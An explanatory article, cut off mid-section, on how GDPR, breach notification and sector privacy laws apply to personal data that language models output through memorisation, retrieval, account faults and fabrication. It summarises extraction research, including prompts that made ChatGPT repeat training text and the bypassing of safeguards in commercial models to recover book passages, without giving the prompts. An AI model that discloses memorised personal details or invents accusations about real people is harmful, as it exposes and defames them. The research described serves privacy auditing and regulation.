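# How Breach Notification and Data Protection Law Applies to Language Model Outputs

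## How does personal data come out of a language model, and which laws are in play?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, generate text that sometimes contains personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Much of this is harmless, such as the name of a novel's author. But the text can also include a stranger's home address, a colleague's salary or an unfounded accusation.

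Two bodies of law are relevant when a language model's answer contains personal data. Data protection law governs how personal data is handled, from collection to deletion. The best-known example is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Breach notification law requires an organisation to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both, after certain failures to keep data safe. Legislators wrote most of these rules with databases and paper files in mind, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Applying them to a chatbot's answer requires knowing something about where the answer came from.

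### How a model produces an answer

Developers begin by collecting enormous quantities of text. Typical sources include Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert guide commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The campaigning group Privacy International explains in *Large language models and data protection* that developers also run their own bots, which download whatever they can reach on news sites, blogs and social media. The collected text includes personal data from those pages. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.

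A language model is trained by guessing the next word in a stretch of text, assigning a probability to every token that might come next. A formula measures how far the guess was from the actual next token, and the training program works out how much each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After thousands or millions of rounds, the developer ends this stage and usually trains the model further on sample conversations and human ratings so that it follows instructions.

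A language model can reproduce personal data from its training text, even though its weights contain no records in which someone could look up a name. Suppose the line "Maria Example, 12 Mill Lane" appeared many times in that text. Each time, training adjusted the weights to make "Mill" slightly more probable after "Maria Example, 12". With enough repetition, the model can produce the full address. This is called memorisation, and how often it happens varies with the model and the text.

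When a user asks a question, the weights stay as they are. The question goes in as tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Mill", "High" and "Station", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities come to about 87%, 12% and 2%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next. In Barberá's account it picks the most probable token. Many chat services instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can bring out an address on one try and something else on the next.

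Along with the user's question, a chat service normally sends the model the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, and often documents it has just fetched. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Its answer therefore draws on both the weights, which were fixed during training, and the input, which the service has just assembled. Barberá makes a related distinction between a model and the system around it, which includes the user interface and other components, and warns that the system carries more risk than the model alone.

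### Four routes into an answer

Memorised training text is the route most specific to language models. It can surface by accident, or someone can query the model to obtain it, which researchers call extraction. Privacy International cites work in which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, obtained potentially sensitive personal data with rather absurd prompts. Ordinary questions may be enough. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist describes getting his own outdated address and phone number from the chatbot. These could have come from old training text, but a chatbot with web search could also find them in an old listing. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) reports that Yael Eiger and two collaborators are studying how people can use chatbots to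 find personal information about individuals.

Retrieval instead puts personal data into the model's input. When a user asks a question, software searches a set of documents or the web and gives the model what it finds. This gives the model more text to work from but does not change the model itself, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. A typical example is a chatbot that can search documents in an external database. If the search reaches a payroll spreadsheet, the model can summarise it like any other document. The risk grows with the number of places the software can search, and Barberá notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf, often need access to email, calendars and financial accounts. Cutting off that access stops the leak, whereas memorised text stays in the model's weights even after the original web page is gone.

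A fault in a chat service can expose one user's conversation to another. These services store past exchanges, and some keep a long-term memory of a user's preferences across sessions. If the software loads the wrong account's history, the model works from a stranger's words, or the screen simply displays the stranger's chat without involving the model. Conversations could also leak more slowly, through training. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. A model could later reproduce text it memorised from them. The privacy failure looks the same to the person concerned, but an engineer can correct an account mix-up, whereas memorised text is stored in the model's weights.

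A language model can produce a false statement about a person that appears nowhere in its training text. The model's probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which, so a false sentence can be as probable as a true one. When the training text contained little about a person, the model may still produce a fluent biography, with an employer and perhaps a criminal record.

Real incidents do not always fit one route. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how Fernando received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from people trying to reach cosmetic clinics or online pharmacies, because Gemini and ChatGPT had mistakenly given out his number as theirs. In a case like this, one cannot tell from the answer alone whether the number came from training text, came from a web page the chatbot had just fetched, or was a string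 of digits that happened to belong to someone.

### An ordinary server leak

AI companies also leak data by leaving files where anyone can open them. 302.ai gives customers access to models from several providers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported that a 302.ai storage bucket (a container for files on rented cloud servers) was open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) lists its contents as 17.6 million files, with images, video and audio making up most of the volume. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reports the same number of files and mentions both business documents and private chats.

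The bucket held more than 144,000 chat logs, with users' prompts, the replies, the name of the model and the time. Some contained dates of birth, contact details or home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Several came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The files went offline after the researchers contacted the company. Tech Times UK reports that Cybernews found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them, and thought the exposure was probably an accident but wasn't certain how the bucket came to be open.

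A similar case had become public earlier in 2026. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes an app whose badly configured database let an independent researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

Both leaks exposed stored conversations, as they could have exposed invoices or any other files, and neither came through a model's answer. An operator in this position can close the opening, count the files and try to work out whose they are. When personal data leaks through an answer, the operator has much less information. One user sees a few lines, which the model might not produce again, and the company may never hear of it unless somebody complains. If the model memorised the text, there is no file to take offline, and if it fabricated the statement, there was never a record. A retrieved document or a misdirected conversation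 is closer to the 302.ai case, since an original exists in a known place.

### Four example leaks

These invented cases give the law something definite to work on.

1. The recited address. A user types a private person's name into a public chatbot and asks how to reach her. The chatbot replies with her full name, phone number and home address. It has run no web search: the details come from its training data. She has never used the chatbot.

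2. The payroll file. A company gives its staff an office assistant, built on another firm's model, that searches the company's documents. An employee asks about staffing costs. The assistant gives him a file with his colleagues' names, social security numbers and salaries, from a folder that he was not meant to see.

3. The stranger's diagnosis. A user of a general-purpose chatbot opens her chat history and finds someone else's conversation there. It concerns a recent medical diagnosis and includes the other user's name. A software fault at the company that runs the chatbot has mixed up the two accounts.

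4. The false crime. A user asks a chatbot about a named man, who is real. The chatbot answers that he committed a crime. He did not, and no document in the training data or the input says that he did.

### Two kinds of law, and who answers to them

Data protection law applies even when nothing has gone wrong. The European Union's GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which Article 4 of the text adopted in 2016 defines to include collection, storage, retrieval, disclosure and erasure, among other operations. A company that gathers web pages with people's names in them is therefore processing personal data before any chatbot answers a question. It needs a lawful basis for doing so, and the people concerned have rights, for example to see their data or to have errors corrected. The training chapter *Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that a false output about an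 identifiable person can still be personal data, because the duty of accuracy applies once information meets the definition.

Breach notification law is narrower than data protection law. It applies when an organisation loses control of data in a way the statute describes, and it sets a deadline for telling the regulator or the people affected. The GDPR contains both data protection and breach notification duties. Its notification duties depend on a "personal data breach", which requires, among other things, a breach of security. A company can therefore violate data protection law through a chatbot's answer without having a breach to report, and it can have a breach to report even if it otherwise handled the data lawfully.

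The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll bureau does for an employer. A supervisory authority, such as Italy's Garante, is the independent public regulator that enforces the rules in a member state. According to Privacy International, OpenAI let users keep their conversations out of training only after the Garante intervened.

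The AI industry distinguishes between providers, which build models or offer them as a service, and deployers, which use a provider's model in their own work or products. These roles do not match neatly with those of controller and processor. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* treats the provider as the likely controller for personal data in training. Once a deployer puts the model to use, the knowledge and control needed to prevent a leak are split between the two. The deployer knows what data it is feeding in and why but usually cannot alter the model, and the provider, which can, knows little about the deployer's business.

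Which rules apply depends on geography and subject matter. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It therefore covers an American chatbot company with users in Spain. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it generally does not cover a private individual who asks the chatbot about a neighbour out of curiosity. That exemption does not extend to the company running the chatbot.

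Every US state has its own breach notification law, which generally protects that state's residents wherever the organisation holding the data is located. These laws cover listed types of personal information, typically a name combined with an item such as a social security number, and so apply to much less data than the GDPR. Some states, including California, also have general privacy statutes. Sector laws apply according to the kind of organisation. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act similarly binds financial institutions. HIPAA can therefore cover a diagnosis that a hospital's chatbot outputs but not the same diagnosis when a patient has typed it into a general-purpose chatbot.

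## How often do models repeat personal data from their training?

The recited address, the first of the four example leaks, is a case of memorisation. How often models memorise such details depends a good deal on what one counts as memorisation. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that memorised personal data can make the model itself personal data. They cite an estimate that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word. That range is too wide to help someone worried about her own phone number. It reflects differences between models and probably also between tests.

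### Exact copies, near copies and facts

Verbatim memorisation means that a model can reproduce a stretch of training text exactly. In the usual test, called discoverable extraction, the tester splits a passage known to be in the training data into two parts, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the first part and checks whether its continuation matches the second. The test normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so the same opening always gives the same result. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), developers use this measure in the reports they publish with new models, although it is better suited to models that simply continue a text than to chatbots that reply to it.

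Approximate memorisation covers outputs that come close to the training text without matching it. One way to measure closeness is to count edits. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

score = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the original)

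When similarity is measured by edit counts, a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit scores 0.9, even though it would reach a stranger. A paragraph about someone's illness with the same score would reveal nearly everything. Edit counts also miss paraphrases, which can carry the same information in quite different words.

A model can also output a true fact about a person without reproducing any sentence it was trained on. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats such a fact as a person, a property and a value, for example Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris. The test compares the sentence "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" with 100 versions that name a wrong place. For each version, a program computes the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability:

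NLL = −Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Paris might score well because many people were born there, so Staufer measures how much more probable the value becomes when the sentence names the actual person instead of "this person". Staufer also uses scrambled versions of the name to correct for any effect of how the name looks. If the true value still ranks first, the fact counts as memorised for that wording.

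Staufer ran this test on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half were well known and half less so. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the true value came first in 38.8% of wordings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When a fact was counted if any wording succeeded, the figure for the well-known group rose above 80%. This looser count seems more relevant to privacy, since a user needs only one wording that works.

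### One query and a thousand queries

Chat services that draw tokens at random have some probability of producing each memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on that probability, whereas a test with greedy decoding shows only whether the text was extracted.

Suppose that one query yields a particular text with probability *q*. It fails to do so with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent queries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The probability of getting the text at least once is therefore

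1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each query has a 0.1% chance of producing the text (*q* = 0.001), 1,000 queries (*n* = 1,000) have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once, because the chance that every query fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A run of 1,000 queries produces the text once on average, but success isn't certain because some runs produce it two or three times and others never do. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 queries.

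If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing memorised text, a developer who tries it once before launch will probably see nothing, but 10,000 users sending it after launch would almost certainly bring the text out. Most queries to a large service, such as requests for cake recipes, have practically no chance of disclosing a given person's address, but small probabilities add up across people. If a million answers each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of disclosing somebody's memorised details, the operator should expect about ten disclosures and will not know which answers contained them.

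Hayes and colleagues give an example in which greedy decoding misses a memorised passage that a user could easily get. The model reproduced 36 tokens of the passage correctly. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked one instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the same model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

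They then tested 10,000 excerpts from the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from the former American energy company. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose public training data includes those emails. A version with 2.8 billion parameters (weights) reproduced 1.3% of the excerpts under greedy decoding and up to 9.04% with enough random tries. The 12-billion-parameter version reproduced 3.07% and up to 16.07%. When the researchers tried emails from outside the training data, even 500,000 queries per email reproduced almost none, so luck explains little of these results. With only a handful of queries, though, random sampling found less than greedy decoding, so developers' published rates may overstate what a typical user sees.

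### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used statistical signs of memorisation to pick out 1,800 of these, then checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorised passages, of which 46 contained people's names in text other than news stories and 32 contained contact details.

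In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT repeat its training text. ChatGPT had looked safer because its additional training had taught it to reply to users instead of continuing web text. For about $200 in query fees, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, which they confirmed by matching them against a large archive of web pages. Of the outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised personal details. Those outputs came from an attack, so the percentage does not measure the rate in normal conversations.

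### Memorised or guessed?

Studies of personal data specifically still rely mostly on older open models, because researchers can check the outputs against the training text. Subramani and colleagues confirmed by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) in Pythia's training data. They then prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each one. The version with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but only about 3% of the ordinary US phone numbers.

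Luo, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) that tests of this kind overstate memorisation. If the preceding text contains a person's name and employer, a model can often assemble the email address without having memorised it. They tested multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, nearly always when this overlap was high. It completed many of the phone numbers only because the prompt included a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

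This casts doubt on some of the 13.6%, since the text before an email address often includes its owner's name. It casts less doubt on an experiment by Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, because some of their prompts contained no text from any real email. They compared 315,000 outputs from seven open models with the contact details in the Enron emails. Across all their prompts, they recovered 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers. Most of what looked like personal data was invented. For example, under one type of prompt, a model wrote an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run of 5,000 prompts, and only 27 were real Enron addresses.

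Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have hit some real addresses by combining a common name with the company's usual format. Guessing does not easily explain the effect of repetition, however:

| Times an email address occurred in the training data | Addresses in the group | Recovered | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
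| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address in an email signature is repeated in every message and quoted reply, so it can easily appear more than 50 times. The rate for phone numbers followed a similar pattern, rising from 1.4% for those that occurred once to 26.3% for the most repeated. Both groups of researchers may well be right about their own data, if models memorise few of the details that occur a few times and many of those that occur constantly. It makes no practical difference to the person whose address is revealed whether the model memorised it or guessed it correctly.

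### Commercial models

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to study the models' outputs instead. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, on 50 kinds of personal fact. The commercial models often gave the religion, party membership or sexual orientation of public figures correctly. A correct full date of birth is good evidence of memorisation, because a random guess would succeed less than once in 35,000 tries. For phone numbers, some models confidently produced "+1", which is only the American dialling code.

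The same researchers tested GPT-4o on 303 ordinary EU residents, who entered their names and chose which facts to check. For 11 of the 50 kinds of fact, the model was right at least 60% of the time. It gave sex or gender correctly for 94.4% of those who asked, sexual orientation for 82.9% and eye colour for 74.3%.

These percentages are weak evidence of memorisation. A first name usually indicates gender, and answering "heterosexual" for everybody would score well. The test also gave the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random pairs of letters, which must help when a trait has only a few possible values. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that the model identified blue eyes correctly even though brown is the most common colour worldwide, but blue eyes are not rare in Europe. The model was correct 50.3%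 of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% of the time for the rest. Staufer and colleagues warn that a correct output alone does not show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the trait or fell back on what is common.

Books provide cleaner evidence that deployed models retain long exact passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in the Claude model and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. Few texts are repeated online as often as this bestseller,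 so these figures cannot be applied to a private person's address. They do show that safeguards in commercial products sometimes failed to prevent the extraction of memorised text. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for their successors.

### Ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied how often models reproduce existing text when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta everyday tasks, such as writing a story, a film review or a tutorial, and searched for matches to the outputs in 10 terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output lay within strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online, though some of those strings are stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained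 a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Overall rates were similar in real conversations from two public collections.

This is useful for copyright but much less so for addresses. "Maria Example, 12 Mill Lane" has 27 characters, so a test that starts at 50 characters would miss it. A request for a travel blog post is also unlikely to bring out anyone's contact details. The user in the first example leak, who types a name and asks how to reach that person, falls between ordinary use and deliberate extraction. She bypasses no safeguard and may have a good reason to ask, but she is asking directly for personal data. Such questions can succeed, as when the Gizmodo journalist got his own old address from ChatGPT, but that case doesn't show how often they do.

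### Who is most exposed

Larger models tend to memorise more. Makhlouf and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in size, using prompts with no real email text. The 160-million-parameter version produced 6 real addresses per run. The 1.4-billion-parameter version, about nine times larger, produced 263, or about 40 times as many. The trend is less regular for facts about people. In Staufer's test, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia did slightly worse on lesser-known people than the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

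Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, raises a separate concern because the data may consist of a few thousand customer emails or patient notes that were never public, and training may go over them several times. The evidence on whether this causes more leaks is mixed. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning increased the number of extractable personal details in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters but did not do so consistently in models with 8 to 12 billion. How often a detail occurred in the fine-tuning data was a poor predictor of whether it leaked. This seems to conflict with the Enron results, though the two experiments concern different stages of training.

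An average rate can hide large differences between people. In the Enron experiment, 2.1% of the email addresses came out at least once, but 83% of those recovered were among the fifth of addresses that occurred most often. A hypothetical model trained on text about a million people might give out the home addresses of 100 of them half the time someone asks, and never give out anyone else's. Its average rate would be 1 in 20,000, and an auditor who tested 1,000 people at random would probably find nothing. But anyone who asked twice for the address of one of those 100 people would probably get it.

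Data protection rights belong to individuals, so a regulator may need an answer about one particular person. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes a public consultation in which Germany's federal data protection authority asked how organisations can determine whether a model contains a specific individual's data. People could test models on themselves, but they may avoid the most important questions. In a survey by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, EU residents worried most about models producing their phone number, medical conditions or home. When other participants could test GPT-4o on themselves, fewer than 3% chose to check their phone number or medical conditions.

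## Does the model itself count as personal data?

A file of model weights contains no readable names, yet someone who runs the model may obtain a stranger's phone number. If the file is personal data, the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that keeps a copy, because storing personal data counts as processing it. Publishing the weights would disclose any personal details the model has memorised, and a thief who copied them from a company's server might cause a personal data breach without running the model. If the file is not personal data, the thief has taken a trade secret, and data protection law does not apply until the model produces an answer about someone.

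The classification also affects what the woman in the recited-address example can demand. The GDPR gives her a right to see her data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. If those rights cover only the chatbot's answers, the provider could perhaps comply by adding a filter that blocks her address. If they also cover the weights, it may have to alter or retrain the model. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars.

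### Hamburg's case that weights store nothing personal

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model stores no personal data. The paper bases this argument on tokens. Denmark's data protection authority had already compared AI models with statistical reports, which contain only aggregate results.

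A typical tokenizer cuts the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model holds no entry for the whole name. Training makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", the ending that would form *Mühe*, German for "effort". The commissioner regards this as a pattern in German that reveals nothing about any particular Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something connected with that person. Tokens and the relationships between them do not, so in the commissioner's view they don't "relate to" anybody, whatever means of identification someone has.

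The fact that single tokens identify nobody does not show that the whole model contains no personal data. Single digits in a phone book identify nobody either, but their arrangement lets a reader find a person's number. Extraction experiments show that the arrangement of a model's weights sometimes lets people recover personal information too.

The commissioner doubts that those experiments matter legally. A model can match its training text by coincidence, and extraction usually takes a deliberate attack. The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that the law prohibits or that require disproportionate effort, and extraction could fall into either category. Breaking through a provider's safeguards may be a crime in Germany, and an attacker needs the training data to confirm a match. The commissioner points out that the $200 researchers spent on extracting text from ChatGPT covered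 only the queries, not their expertise, their time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

That comparison, however, serves to prove memorisation to other researchers. A stalker who receives a correct address can check it by going there.

Under the commissioner's position, data protection law does not apply to a company storing a model on its own server, and a deployer may still use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. It also means people can request access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model's weights. The commissioner still advises deployers to use filters to guard against extraction.

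### Two replies

Nolte and colleagues answer that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A JPEG of someone's face is also just numbers until software displays it. They reject the Danish comparison because nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get facts about that person back. Outputs are often inaccurate, but that doesn't help a developer, since partly wrong details can still identify someone.

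They also ran an experiment on GPT-J 6B, an older open model, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Using MEMIT, a method that rewrites facts by changing selected weights, they changed the answer to "Macron". The model's answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. This is evidence against the Hamburg commissioner's statement that nobody can adjust particular parameters without endangering the whole model. But the model still answered "Trump" when they reworded the prompt, which shows how difficult erasure would be. They chose a famous man to avoid exposing anyone, so the experiment cannot show how many private people's details a model holds.

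If Nolte and colleagues are right, a developer has to answer access requests about the weights. They suggest that the developer could run structured prompts about the person making the request, or ask her to propose some, and send her the results as approximations. It would also have to tell her that nobody can extract everything a model has memorised.

Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article from a Swiss law firm, rejects Hamburg's position but also the assumption that every model is always personal data. It compares a model to a vault and the prompt to its key. If nobody with access to the vault is reasonably likely to use the key, the vault holds no personal data as far as they are concerned. Vischer would therefore ask:

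1. Who writes the prompts, and who sees the answers?
2. Are those people reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring out personal data the prompt did not already contain, and can they tell whom it concerns?
3. Does the answer stay the same when the wording changes, and when the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) changes?

The third question is meant to distinguish stored facts from guesses. Vischer asked GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The model gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three temperatures, and 11 October when the question was reworded. Vischer concluded that the model contained the month and year but not the day. For Donald Trump, it reliably gave 14 June 1946. But when asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, it gave 11 October with fairly high probability, so the model did seem to contain the day under the longer name.

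Looking for a stable answer can miss memorised text that the model produces on only some tries. A person whose real phone number appears once in 50 attempts has reason to complain even if the other 49 answers vary. Vischer's second question also depends on predicting what users will ask. A company that uses a model to summarise contracts can plausibly say that its staff won't ask it for strangers' birthdays. Vischer thought that the provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures but might not have to expect them about anyone else "until it is shown" that people ask them. By 2026, journalists had reported questions about private individuals, and chatbots' answers to them, often enough to make it hard for a provider to argue that it didn't expect them.

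### The European regulators' test

Ireland's supervisory authority referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September 2024. The resulting *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original text. The opinion guides national authorities, including Hamburg's, but courts can disagree with it.

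The analysis begins with what the developer built the model to do. If the purpose is to provide personal data from the training set, the model cannot be anonymous. One of the EDPB's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to imitate it. Other models need a case-by-case assessment. To count as anonymous, a model must meet both of these conditions, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

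- The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. This includes probabilistic extraction.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that reliably reveals a few people's details fails the test even if the average likelihood is low. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Authorities should look at the training data, how the developer releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, and how much time, money and technology identification would take. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people.

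A developer can support its claim with evidence from each stage of its work. It can show that it left out unsuitable sources, removed or disguised personal data before training, or used differential privacy, a training technique that adds random noise to limit the influence of any one record. It can describe its output filters, though the EDPB observes that these may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights. It can also submit audits and the results of attacks on its own model, such as attempts to extract training text or to work out whether a given person's data was in the training set (membership inference). Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack, and none of this evidence is conclusive.

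The burden of proof falls on the developer. If an authority can't confirm the claim of anonymity from the documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Vischer would instead require the complainant or the authority to show that users are likely to enter a prompt that draws out personal data, and that the answer comes from the model. Because memorisation is so hard to measure, who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases.

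### When the training was unlawful

If a developer had no lawful basis for using people's data in training, the EDPB says an authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing for a time or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may take into account that retraining would solve the problem. How the unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on which of three scenarios applies.

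In the first scenario, the company that unlawfully trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data. An order to delete the data would also stop the company from using it in its service. Without such an order, authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the service unlawful too. If the company relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, those interests must be weighed against the rights of the people concerned, and the unlawful training is a factor in that assessment.

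In the second case, the model contains personal data and another company deploys it. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement, with closer checks for riskier uses. This contradicts Hamburg's view that a developer's violations do not affect a deployer.

In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training has no effect on its later use. The regulation still covers personal data that users type in. A developer whose training may have been unlawful therefore has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous, but the EDPB warns that asserting this is not enough.

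### Personal data for whom?

The Court of Justice has since made clear that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks, had collected from people affected by a bank's collapse. The board passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the board could match the codes to people, so it argued that Deloitte had received no personal data and that the board had no duty to tell the commenters about Deloitte.

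The court accepted that coded data is not automatically personal for every recipient. But the board still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and they were personal data for the board at that point. An organisation's obligations therefore still apply even if the recipient cannot identify anyone.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a July 2026 draft, turns this into a general method. An assessor lists everyone for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous and asks what each could realistically do with it. If a company processes data for a controller, the assessor applies the controller's perspective, so a cloud firm that stores weights for a provider holds personal data if the provider does. The EDPB warns against relying on a "lack of motivation", since motives change and people also identify others by accident. This warning weakens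 Vischer's second question, which depends partly on whether users have an interest in asking.

The draft also addresses how to tell memorised data from guesses. Suppose one model is trained on the full dataset and a second on the same data with everything about Maria removed. If an inference about Maria works equally well with both models, it doesn't come from her data. For example, both might produce her work email address because her employer uses a standard format. If the first model gives her home phone number in 5% of its answers and the second never does, the number comes from her records. Retraining a large commercial model for each person who complains is impractical, so this comparison is better suited to experiments on small models. The EDPB would also accept a demonstration that general knowledge was enough to produce the inference.

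In another of the draft's examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right but cannot tell which, so the inference does not identify anybody. The same reasoning could apply to the models that Makhlouf and colleagues tested, which mixed a few real email addresses with many invented ones. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can test a phone number by calling it.

The EDPB's draft guidelines treat a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as personal whenever the holder does not handle the parts separately. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, interprets this as allowing each record to be assessed on its own. But a model's weights do not divide into records, so one extractable address could bring the whole file under the GDPR. According to Sidley, the consultation ends on 30 October 2026, and the firm expects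 much of the text to remain in the final version. The definition of personal data is also in dispute in the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law.

### Open weights and a filtered service

Suppose two developers have trained identical models that memorised the address of the woman in the first example leak. One publishes the weights, and the other offers the model only through a chat service that filters out home addresses.

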